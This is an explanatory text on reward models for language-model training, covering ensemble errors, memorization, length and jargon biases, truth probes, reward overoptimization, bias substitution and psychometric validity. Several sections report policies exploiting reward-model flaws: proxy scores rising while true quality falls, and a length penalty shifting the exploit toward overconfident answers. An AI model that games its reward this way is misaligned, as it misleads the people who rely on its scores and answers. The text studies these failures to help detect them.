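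Averaging the models' probabilities reduces only the errors that the models don't share, as with a majority vote among labelers. If five classifiers each gave a short helpful answer a probability of 0.21 because of how the engineers had coded its length, their average would also be 0.21.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on the average score of five reward models, each from a different pretraining run, and found several errors that the models shared. About half of the policy's answers were formatted as lists, and the same was true of policies trained on three of the five models individually. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of answers were lists, and the share was about the same for preferred and rejected answers. The labels therefore showed no overall preference for lists, yet averaging the models didn't remove the tendency to favor them.

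### What a reward model memorizes

A reward model may also predict some training labels with a general rule and memorize others. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by training the same model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data. Each comparison was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other 5. For each comparison, they calculated

memorization = (average probability of the recorded choice when trained on it) − (average probability when not trained on it)

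Suppose a model fits two recorded choices equally well, giving each a probability of 0.95 after training on them. Without that training, it gives one 0.90 and the other 0.40. Memorization is the difference between the probabilities with and without training: 0.05 for the first choice, which the model could nearly have predicted from other examples, and 0.55 for the second. The researchers kept all of a person's comparisons together so that a model couldn't learn someone's tastes from one comparison and use them on another.

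They used PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings described earlier, and the English part of Community Alignment, a dataset in which people chose the best of four answers. To find out which comparisons the models memorized, they collected features of each answer, such as length, emotion and whether it refused the request, along with the datasets' information about users and chatbots. They then trained a small network to predict memorization from these features and measured how much each group of features affected its predictions. Numbers are comparable only within a column.

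| Features | Effect in PRISM | Effect in Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which language model wrote each answer | 0.45 | One model wrote every answer |
| How strongly people preferred the chosen answer | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Characteristics of the user | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The answers in PRISM come from 21 language models. The reward model didn't have their names, but it could distinguish their styles, and it learned to score some models' answers above others'. This often predicted users' choices correctly, because users liked roughly the same models. But when a user preferred an answer from a generally unpopular model, the reward model often got the comparison wrong unless that comparison was in its training data. Favoring some models' answers may be partly justified, since better language models do write better answers. It would still be unreliable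 for a new model that wrote in the style of a weak one, and a held-out set with answers from the same 21 models wouldn't reveal the problem.

In Community Alignment, the reward model did much worse on new comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or choice of topics that would explain this, but they found that most of these people joined in a second wave of recruitment, meant to include more people with less education. They conclude that the reward model memorized an artifact of how the data were collected. But education and recruitment wave overlap so closely that the analysis can't show which one matters. People with less education may instead have had preferences that the rest of the data didn't predict.

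As the example at the start of this section would suggest, the reward model predicted new comparisons better when people had chosen the longer or more complex answer than when they had chosen the shorter or simpler one. It had to memorize the exceptions, and in PRISM the most heavily memorized comparisons included some where the preferred answer was a single word. The reward model also more easily predicted a preference for answers that complied with the request than a preference for refusals.

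Strong preferences were easy to fit in training but had less effect on new comparisons. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that models waste capacity by memorizing easy cases, where widening the score gap keeps reducing the loss. Their training loss for PRISM included the strength of each preference, which may explain some of the effect. But the effect also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss didn't include preference strength.

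The main experiment used a model with only 1 billion parameters and trained an additional set 2% as large. Training continued for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out comparisons was highest after one, so the models memorized more than a developer would normally allow. When the researchers repeated a smaller version of the experiment on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model, the memorization measures were strongly correlated with the original ones and the same features mattered most. They caution against extending the findings to models with more than 10 billion parameters. They describe the results as associations, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reward models used length or writing style to make their predictions.

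### Adding length and jargon on purpose

Editing an answer gives more direct evidence of what a reward model responds to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to increase one feature, such as length or jargon, while keeping the rest the same. They then had it rewrite the result to reduce that feature, and compared the two rewritten versions so that any general effect of rewriting applied to both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of comparisons.

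The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often, so a strong preference for a feature isn't in itself a mistake. Rewriting may change more than the intended feature, but this can't by itself explain why the models' choices differed from people's, because both judged the same texts.

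Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time, which is a weak association. Jargon may have appeared mostly in answers that were better for other reasons. If so, the training data would contain few comparisons that distinguish a preference for jargon from a preference for expertise.

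The researchers made such comparisons by taking pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, adding it to the rejected answer, and keeping the original preference. For each feature, they continued training the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples, most or all of them made this way.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
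| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The models' disagreement with people clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon. It may have risen for structure and sycophancy, because the original models had chosen structured answers about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often. Average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed almost the same, so a developer who used that score to compare the models before and after would have missed a drop of more than 25 points in how often they chose jargon.

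### A probe for truth

Researchers meet the same difficulty when they try to read a language model's knowledge from its internal activity. To detect truth, they record the model's activity as it processes many statements labeled true or false, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from that activity. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested such probes on negated statements and found that they failed to generalize.

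A probe could pass the first test and fail the second. For example, it might have learned to detect whether the statement is true, or whether the statement names a city and a country that belong together.

| Statement | True? | City and country belong together? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

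A probe trained to classify statements as true or false from a language model's internal representations could learn whether a statement is true, or whether it would be true with any "not" removed. If the training set contains only statements without "not", both rules fit it equally well, and so does any mixture of them. A probe that learned the second rule would get every negated statement wrong, while a mixture could score near 50% on them. Adding negated statements to the training set would rule out the second rule, but it wouldn't distinguish truth from what most people believe unless the set also included common misconceptions. Even if a probe fails on negated statements, the language model may still represent truth internally, because the probe may have picked up a different signal that fit its training labels just as well.

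### Does pretraining favor the intended rule?

A developer might object that these examples exaggerate the problem, because reward models start from a large language model already trained on a great deal of text about what makes an answer accurate or useful. If that model represents helpfulness as clearly as length, a few thousand comparisons might be enough to teach the reward model to score helpfulness rather than length, as Burns and colleagues suggest in their work on weak teachers. In the logistic example, starting the helpfulness weight at 2 raised the prediction for a short helpful answer from 0.50 to 0.73 without any new data.

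Some evidence from image classifiers supports this. Besides ResNet-50, D'Amour and colleagues tested 30 copies of a much larger model pretrained on 300 million images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings, the larger model averaged 52.0% accuracy, compared with 25.9% for ResNet-50. Two copies of the larger model disagreed on 25.3% of these photographs, compared with 50.9% for two copies of ResNet-50. The two models differed in size, architecture and pretraining, so the improvement can't be credited to pretraining alone. Copies of the larger model still disagreed far more on ObjectNet than on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, where they disagreed 9.4% of the time.

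Experiments with language models suggest that pretraining doesn't reliably lead to the intended rule. If it did, the choice of pretraining run wouldn't affect what a reward model learned, as it did in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. How much different versions of BERT relied on gender also depended partly on the pretraining run. And the reward models that chose jargon more than twice as often as people did were all built on pretrained language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

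Eisenstein and colleagues found no consistent trend in agreement between reward models as size increased from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The rate at which models from different pretraining runs chose the same output as the best of 16 fell from 44.7% to 40.0% for summaries and rose from 40.6% to 43.6% for an assistant's answers. Many current models are far larger, and they might still converge on the same rule. Even if agreement rose with size, developers would need examples that distinguish the intended rule from alternatives, because models can also agree on an unintended rule, such as preferring lists.

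## Does a good fit survive when the score is optimized?

Developers usually test a reward model on typical answers, then use it to find or produce unusual ones. Suppose the company with the two buttons generates 100 answers to each question and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. Its engineers measured the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of answers, but users now see only the top 1% by score. An answer can score that high because it is good or because the classifier overrates it. Training a policy on the scores changes the classifier's inputs further, since the policy may learn to write answers that were rare or absent in the log.

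A reward model's accuracy can differ between two sets of answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to guide a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, and treated another reward model's rankings as the truth. One reward model, trained only on answers from the public preference dataset UltraFeedback, correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from that dataset but only 58.7% of pairs that Pythia had written. Another, trained only on Pythia's answers, correctly ranked 63.0% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the Pythia pairs. An engineer who tested both on UltraFeedback would choose the first, although the second is better at ranking the answers Pythia produces at the start of training.

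### The best of 100 answers

Suppose each answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Such a score puts 75% of random pairs in the right order, which is typical of the reward models described so far. The score's standard deviation is √2, or 1.414. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of 2.51 × 1.414 = 3.55. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of that score, or 1.77.

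The average error over all answers is zero, so selection alone produced the error of 1.77. Selection is still worthwhile, though. Choosing the best of 100 answers by their true quality would give an average quality of 2.51, and selecting by this imperfect score achieves 71% of that gain.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when quality and the score's error follow independent bell curves, the share of a high score that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. They call the shortfall "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If this were the only problem, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set would always raise expected quality.

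Rare large errors change that. Suppose 1% of answers are no better or worse than the rest but contain something, such as an invented official endorsement, that adds 10 to their score. The last column of the table shows the effect on selection.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the pick | Average quality of the pick | Quality with rare large errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
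| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.06 |

With 10 answers, usually none has an endorsement. With 100, at least one does 63% of the time, and an endorsed answer then nearly always gets the highest score. With 1,000, about ten have one, and the winner is in effect the highest-scoring of those ten. Yet the share of random pairs ranked correctly falls only from 75% to 74.5%, so an ordinary accuracy check would probably miss the problem.

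Heavy-tailed errors, where very large values are more common than under a bell curve, have a similar effect because the highest scores then come mainly from error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argued in 2024 that the usual penalty on the policy's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting point doesn't solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed.

Correlation between error and quality can raise or lower the quality of the top-scoring answer. With bell-curve error, the top-scoring answer of 100 has an average quality of 1.77 if there is no correlation, 2.17 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1.25 if it is −0.5. The worst case is when rare large errors occur on low-quality answers. If answers with invented endorsements were 2 units worse than the rest, the top-scoring answer of 1,000 would have an average quality of −0.94, well below that of an answer picked at random, even though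 the score would still order 73.7% of random pairs correctly.

### Proxy scores and gold scores

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes with further optimization. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, holding back a tenth for testing. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

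The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score followed

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy's size and its training data. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the first formula, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. Best-of-N sampling has a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak would occur at about 1,400 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

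Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to optimization producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For such answers, a learned shortcut such as length may no longer indicate quality.

Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than none. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with equal loss on held-out labels withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or data. A better fit therefore allowed further optimization but didn't remove the peak in gold score. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, although they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

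The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimization when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues measured the gap between the proxy and the synthetic gold model that supplied its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. If the gold model scores flattery too highly, a policy that learns to flatter raises its gold score. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, so they may share mistakes that two human judges wouldn't share. For both reasons, the curves don't show where human-judged quality would peak.

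Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain from optimizing can't exceed

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Best-of-100 sampling has a divergence of 3.6, which limits the gain to 2.69σ, slightly above the 2.51 that perfect selection achieves in the example. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger divergence doesn't raise the limit. More data helps slowly, since going from 1,000 to a million comparisons raises the data limit by only about 40% (with p = 1).

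Aouad and colleagues tested this formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. But the labels again came from the gold model, so the formula doesn't cover systematic faults in human labels.

### When fixing one bias creates another

A developer who notices that a policy exploits a reward model's bias toward long answers might subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on an existing reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. They used three penalty strengths, with four training runs at each.

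| Measure | No penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer of the open-ended questions correctly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy nearly unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to optimization pressure moving from length to confidence, which reward models also tend to favor. But the rise in confidence is small, and the accuracy figure of 0.41 has a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment used only one small policy and one reward model, so it shows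 that a length penalty can do unexpected harm, but not how often this happens.

Developers usually check such a repair on a fixed set of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. They prove that no score computed on these answers can always distinguish a repaired bias from a relocated one, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer. In the proof, they vary only the policy that the developers will train, while the audit answers, their true quality, and the reward models before and after the repair stay the same. Any audit score is therefore the same in every case, but the trained policies differ.

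In a simplified example, a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality, and the repair removes length. In the proof's setting, with the KL penalty's coefficient set to 1, training changes each feature's average by that feature's covariance with the total reward among the starting policy's answers. Removing length from the reward therefore subtracts each feature's covariance with length from its average after training.

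| Starting policy | Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Repair's effect on confidence | Repair's effect on quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Policy A improves when training stops rewarding length, because its longer answers tend to be worse. The same change makes policy B's answers worse and more confident, since its longer answers tend to be better and less confident. The audit answers come from neither policy, so they can't be used to predict which of these will happen.

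The proof depends on that separation. If the audit answers were sampled from the starting policy, engineers could estimate the effect of training by giving more weight to answers with higher scores. But this estimate is unreliable when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely produces, because the sample would contain few of them.

To tell whether a change to a reward model has fixed a flaw or moved it to another feature, engineers need to optimize a policy against the old and new reward models and compare the resulting answers. They have to measure how the answers differ in true quality and in other features that the policy might exploit. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-N sampling or a short training run, tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting policy. They surveyed 30 published works on such repairs,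 and none reported all the evidence needed. Even a complete test covers only the features that the engineers chose to measure.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published fixes. The first was a length correction. When they pooled answers to different prompts, it reduced the average correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the four strongest reward models tended to give shorter answers higher scores after the correction. For three of them, this new bias was larger than their original length bias.

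### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor choice for training a policy. Suppose the policy writes answers A and B with equal probability, and A is better. The gradient that makes A more probable is 0.5 × 0.5 × the difference between their scores. This is 0.25 if A scores 1 and B scores 0, but 0.005 if they score 0.51 and 0.49, so learning starts 50 times more slowly. Putting different reward models on a common scale doesn't help if most of the scale separates answers that the policy almost never writes, such as gibberish, from all the others.

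Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a reward model's scores have low variance across the answers that the policy is likely to write, the policy takes a long time to improve by any fixed amount. Their lower bound on this time grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies the bound by ten. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one that gives a much higher score to one good answer.

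To test this, they took the reward model that served as the true reward and compressed the differences between its scores without changing their order. Its accuracy was therefore still 100%, but the variance of its scores was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for five ordinary reward models. Pythia improved more slowly with it than with the less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of those models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, policies trained on the less accurate models stopped improving sooner, and their true reward could fall.

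After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.40 with accuracy on both kinds of answers combined. The comparison deliberately included a perfectly accurate model with compressed scores, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

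The compressed reward model ranks answers correctly but trains a policy too slowly. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so with this model it would always pick the best available answer. In the example with invented endorsements, the reward model gives its highest scores to answers that don't deserve them. Engineers can distinguish the two failures by tracking both the reward model's score and an independent measure of quality during training. If neither rises much, the policy may be learning too slowly, and a wider spread of scores or longer training may help. If the score climbs while quality stalls or falls, more training will probably make things worse. Razin and colleagues saw this second pattern with the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B. Of the four reward models they compared, its scores varied the most and rose the most in training, but because it was inaccurate,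 true reward didn't rise to match.

### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared nine public reward models by the policies they produced. They used each reward model to rank 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of rankings by direct preference optimization. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models and cast 12,190 votes.

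The table gives each policy's rating from these votes, with a margin of error of about 10 points. It also shows how often each reward model scored a correct program higher than an incorrect one.

| Reward model used in training | Correct program preferred | Policy's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 68% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 44% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 74% | 1200 |
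| ArmoRM-8B | 54% | 1189 |
| None (original model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-8B | 52% | 1176 |
| Skywork-27B | 59% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 58% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 49% | 1172 |

The best predictor of these ratings was a reward model's accuracy on other human choices from Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.77. But with only nine models, the 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues found this predictor by comparing many. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, which may partly reflect the choice of models, since all nine were popular and did well on RewardBench. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the ratings slightly better than average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

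*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) tests the link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy under stronger optimization. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the study trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and treated each in turn as the gold standard for the others. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality.

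Lamparth and colleagues also describe two smaller tests. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues trained policies on four reward models, and the reward model with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the worst policy. But the policies' average results differed by only 1.2 points, and each policy was trained only once. In 2023, Shen and colleagues gave a reward model extra training that changed its accuracy by at most one percentage point, yet human raters found the resulting policy clearly more useful.

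These results support using accuracy to screen out poor reward models, but not to choose between two good ones whose accuracy differs by a point or two, especially if the test answers come from a source other than the policy.

### How much optimization is useful?

Optimizing a learned score can still be worthwhile. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, five of the nine policies had higher ratings than the original model, four of them by more than the margin of error. The best was 38 points ahead, which implies that people would prefer its answers to the original's about 55% of the time. The other four policies were statistically indistinguishable from the original, so training on an unsuitable reward model gained nothing but did no clear harm by this measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states more generally that a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly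 accurate reward model.

The experiments with gold models also showed gains before any decline. Knowing when to stop training is difficult because the reward model's score keeps rising after the gold model's score peaks. Averaging several reward models can delay the decline, but not if they share an error. Developers can instead collect new human judgments of the policy's answers at several points in training. They can also retrain the reward model on those answers, so that its training data includes the kind of text it now has to score.

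Frick and colleagues trained on answers that the original model had already written. They note that methods in which the policy keeps generating new answers may carry a greater risk of over-optimization. They did find signs of over-optimization in best-of-N sampling on programming tasks, where automatic tests check whether the code is correct. With many of the reward models, the share of correct picks eventually fell as the number of candidate programs rose toward 32.

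Human voters may also miss such errors. InternLM2-7B scored the correct program higher in 44% of pairs, worse than guessing, yet the policy trained with it had the third-highest rating of the nine. Visitors also asked about things other than programming and may have liked the policy's answers for good reasons, but the rating doesn't measure whether its programs worked.

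## What evidence would show that a model measures the construct?

Whether InternLM2-7B's scores measure quality depends on whether we give more weight to the programming tests or to the voters. It also depends on what it takes for a score to measure something that nobody observes directly. Psychologists have long argued about this second question, because they test for intelligence and anxiety but can't observe either directly.

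### Three accounts of validity

Operationalists hold that a measuring procedure defines the quantity it measures. They could define hunger, for example, as the number of hours since an animal last ate. On this view, the company with the two buttons can define helpfulness as "the user pressed the button" and check only how well its classifier predicts presses. It could even define helpfulness as the classifier's own output, and would then need to check only whether the procedure gives repeatable results.

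Dell and Rambachan reject defining a concept as whatever a language model measures. Under that definition, two researchers who used different prompts would be studying different concepts, and old findings would need to be re-examined with every new model. Reward models have the same problem, since a developer who retrained one with a new random seed would be measuring a different quantity but would still call it "helpfulness".

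Sometimes a model only needs to predict the label. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give the example of an employer who tests applicants with blocks. The employer cares only whether the score predicts something useful, not how well people handle blocks. A company that wants to forecast button presses is in the same position. But Cronbach and Meehl point out that test users often have to make predictions about new situations, where nobody has yet measured how well the test predicts. A company that applies its classifier to a new kind of question, or uses it to train a policy, is relying on a broader claim about what the score means.

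Cronbach and Meehl propose to support the claim that a test measures a construct with a nomological network, a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when the students are told they have failed a psychology exam. The scores can be used to predict sweating without deciding what the test measures. But if someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition. In the example, the scores also correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how much painful shocks disrupt thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does.

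To validate a reward model in this way, its developers would write down what they expect of helpful answers, for example that people who receive them finish their tasks more often and that experts who check the facts rate them highly. They would then test whether answers with higher scores meet these expectations better. Success would support their interpretation of the score without proving it, since in Cronbach and Meehl's words a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct.'" It would also persuade only people who share those expectations. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive might reject evidence that convinces someone who takes it to mean informative.

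In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that this tradition puts too much emphasis on correlations. They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They therefore think researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes.

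This account raises two difficulties for a helpfulness score. If informativeness and emotional support are separate attributes, there may be no single attribute for the score to measure. Even if there is one, the score measures it only if the attribute affects the score. If the tax office renames a form, an answer that gives the old name stops being helpful, but a reward model that takes only the prompt and the answer as input will score it as before. Such a model can respond to clarity, which is a property of the text, but to usefulness only through signs of it in the text. The definition also sets no minimum for how much of the variation in scores must come from the attribute, so developers still have to find out how much comes from other sources.

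### Agreement with an independent measure

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum. Both are agreement between attempts to measure the same trait, but the methods are very similar for reliability and very different for validity. By this standard, held-out accuracy is closer to a reliability check, because the held-out marks come from the same button and the same kind of user as the training marks. For a more independent comparison, the company could have tax advisers check answers against official guidance, then correlate their ratings with the classifier's scores.

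A high correlation would show that the scores and the ratings reflect something in common, but that might not be helpfulness. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a toxicity classifier that agrees with human labels because both treat African American English as toxic. A low correlation is also ambiguous, since the problem could be the scores, the ratings or the assumption that both measure the same thing.

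Li and colleagues recommend reporting how reliable the expert ratings are, because unreliable ratings limit how strongly any measure can correlate with them. If two advisers' ratings of the same answers correlate at 0.49, and their errors are independent and equally large, even a perfect measure of what they both perceive would correlate at only 0.70 (the square root of 0.49) with either adviser's ratings.

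A measure can eventually replace the expert judgments it was first checked against. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which people first associated with what felt hot. Thermometer readings roughly agreed with this sensation but were more regular, showing, for example, a nearly constant melting point for a given material. People eventually trusted the thermometer over their skin. A reward model could likewise become a better measure of helpfulness than the annotators who trained it, but agreement with those annotators couldn't establish this. Its developers would need to show that its scores relate more regularly than the annotators' ratings to other things that helpfulness should affect.

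### Separation from unwanted traits

A measure can also fail because it agrees too closely with measures of something else. To detect this, Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and more strongly than measures of different traits do, even when those share a method. The pattern of correlations among the traits should also be similar whichever method researchers use.

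Measures often fail these tests. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyze, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with one another, but ratings of a trait correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with the word-association measure of the same trait. The children may have formed a general impression of each classmate and let it influence every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect.

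Annotators who rate each answer for helpfulness, honesty and tone could base all three ratings on one overall impression. Three reward models, each trained on one set of ratings, would then give very similar scores, but this would not be evidence that honest answers tend to be helpful.

Sometimes the problem is the supposed trait, which may not be distinct from other traits. In a 1936 study of a social intelligence test, three of the subtests correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another. Each correlated at least as strongly, from 0.31 to 0.48, with a similar subtest from a test of general mental alertness. The study gave no support for treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

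### Length and helpfulness

Suppose a reward model's scores on several hundred answers correlate 0.55 with experts' ratings of helpfulness and 0.60 with the answers' lengths, and the experts' ratings correlate 0.50 with length. The scores then correlate more strongly with length than with the trait they're meant to measure. But since experts also tend to rate longer answers higher, even a good measure of helpfulness would correlate somewhat with length.

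The partial correlation estimates how strongly score and helpfulness are related among answers of the same length:

(0.55 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.50²)) = 0.25/0.693 = 0.36

If the score were related to helpfulness only through length, and all the relations were linear, the score and helpfulness would correlate at 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. The actual correlation is 0.25 higher, and the denominator of the partial correlation formula rescales this difference because length is held constant. Length alone accounts for 25% of the variance in the experts' ratings, while length and score together account for 35%. Li and colleagues call such an improvement incremental validity. The score's partial correlation with length, controlling for helpfulness, is 0.45, so among equally helpful answers, longer ones still tend to score higher.

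The partial correlation of 0.36 is evidence that the score reflects more than length, but several causes could produce it. The reward model might respond to helpfulness, or it might respond to length and a confident tone that experts also favor. If, among answers of equal length, confidence correlates 0.6 with the score and 0.6 with the ratings, confidence alone would produce a partial correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, even if the score doesn't respond to helpfulness. The engineers could measure confidence and control for that too, but a critic could then suggest another trait.

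Controlling for length can also hide part of the effect of helpfulness on the score, because adding a missing step can make an answer both more helpful and longer. Random error in the experts' ratings also lowers the partial correlation. If it makes up 30% of the variance in those ratings, correcting for it raises the partial correlation from 0.36 to 0.47.

Developers also have to decide which traits are unwanted. Li and colleagues tested a classifier that detects gratitude in comments from GoEmotions, a dataset labeled by emotion. Length and punctuation explained only 2% of the variance in its scores, but features meant to capture topic explained 78%. Li and colleagues treat this as a sign that the score largely reflects nuisance traits. But the topic features came from the words in the comments, and words such as "thanks" are good evidence of gratitude. Those features alone ranked a comment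 that people had labeled with gratitude above one they hadn't 96.6% of the time, and adding the classifier's score raised this to 98.3%. The classifier also made mistakes that a keyword search would make, such as giving a high score to a comment that sarcastically thanked an ungrateful person.

### Known groups and edited answers

Researchers can also compare groups that ought to differ. Thurstone and Chave showed that church members and people who didn't attend church scored differently on a scale of attitudes toward the church. Cronbach and Meehl note that equal scores would have cast serious doubt on the scale, but that scores matching group membership too closely would also have been suspicious, because some people who attend church dislike it. The company could compare answers written by tax advisers with answers that contain known errors. If the scores didn't differ, the classifier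 would be a poor guide to accuracy on tax questions. A difference would be weaker evidence for the classifier, because advisers may also write longer answers in a more professional tone.

Controlled edits remove many of these alternatives. The engineers could take an answer that names the wrong tax form, correct only that error, and see whether the score rises. They could also add polite filler without changing the advice, which should leave the score about the same. Because the engineers choose what to change, this is a more direct test than a correlation of the causal relation that Borsboom and colleagues require. Reward models failed a version of this test, described earlier, in which they favored added jargon far more often than people did.

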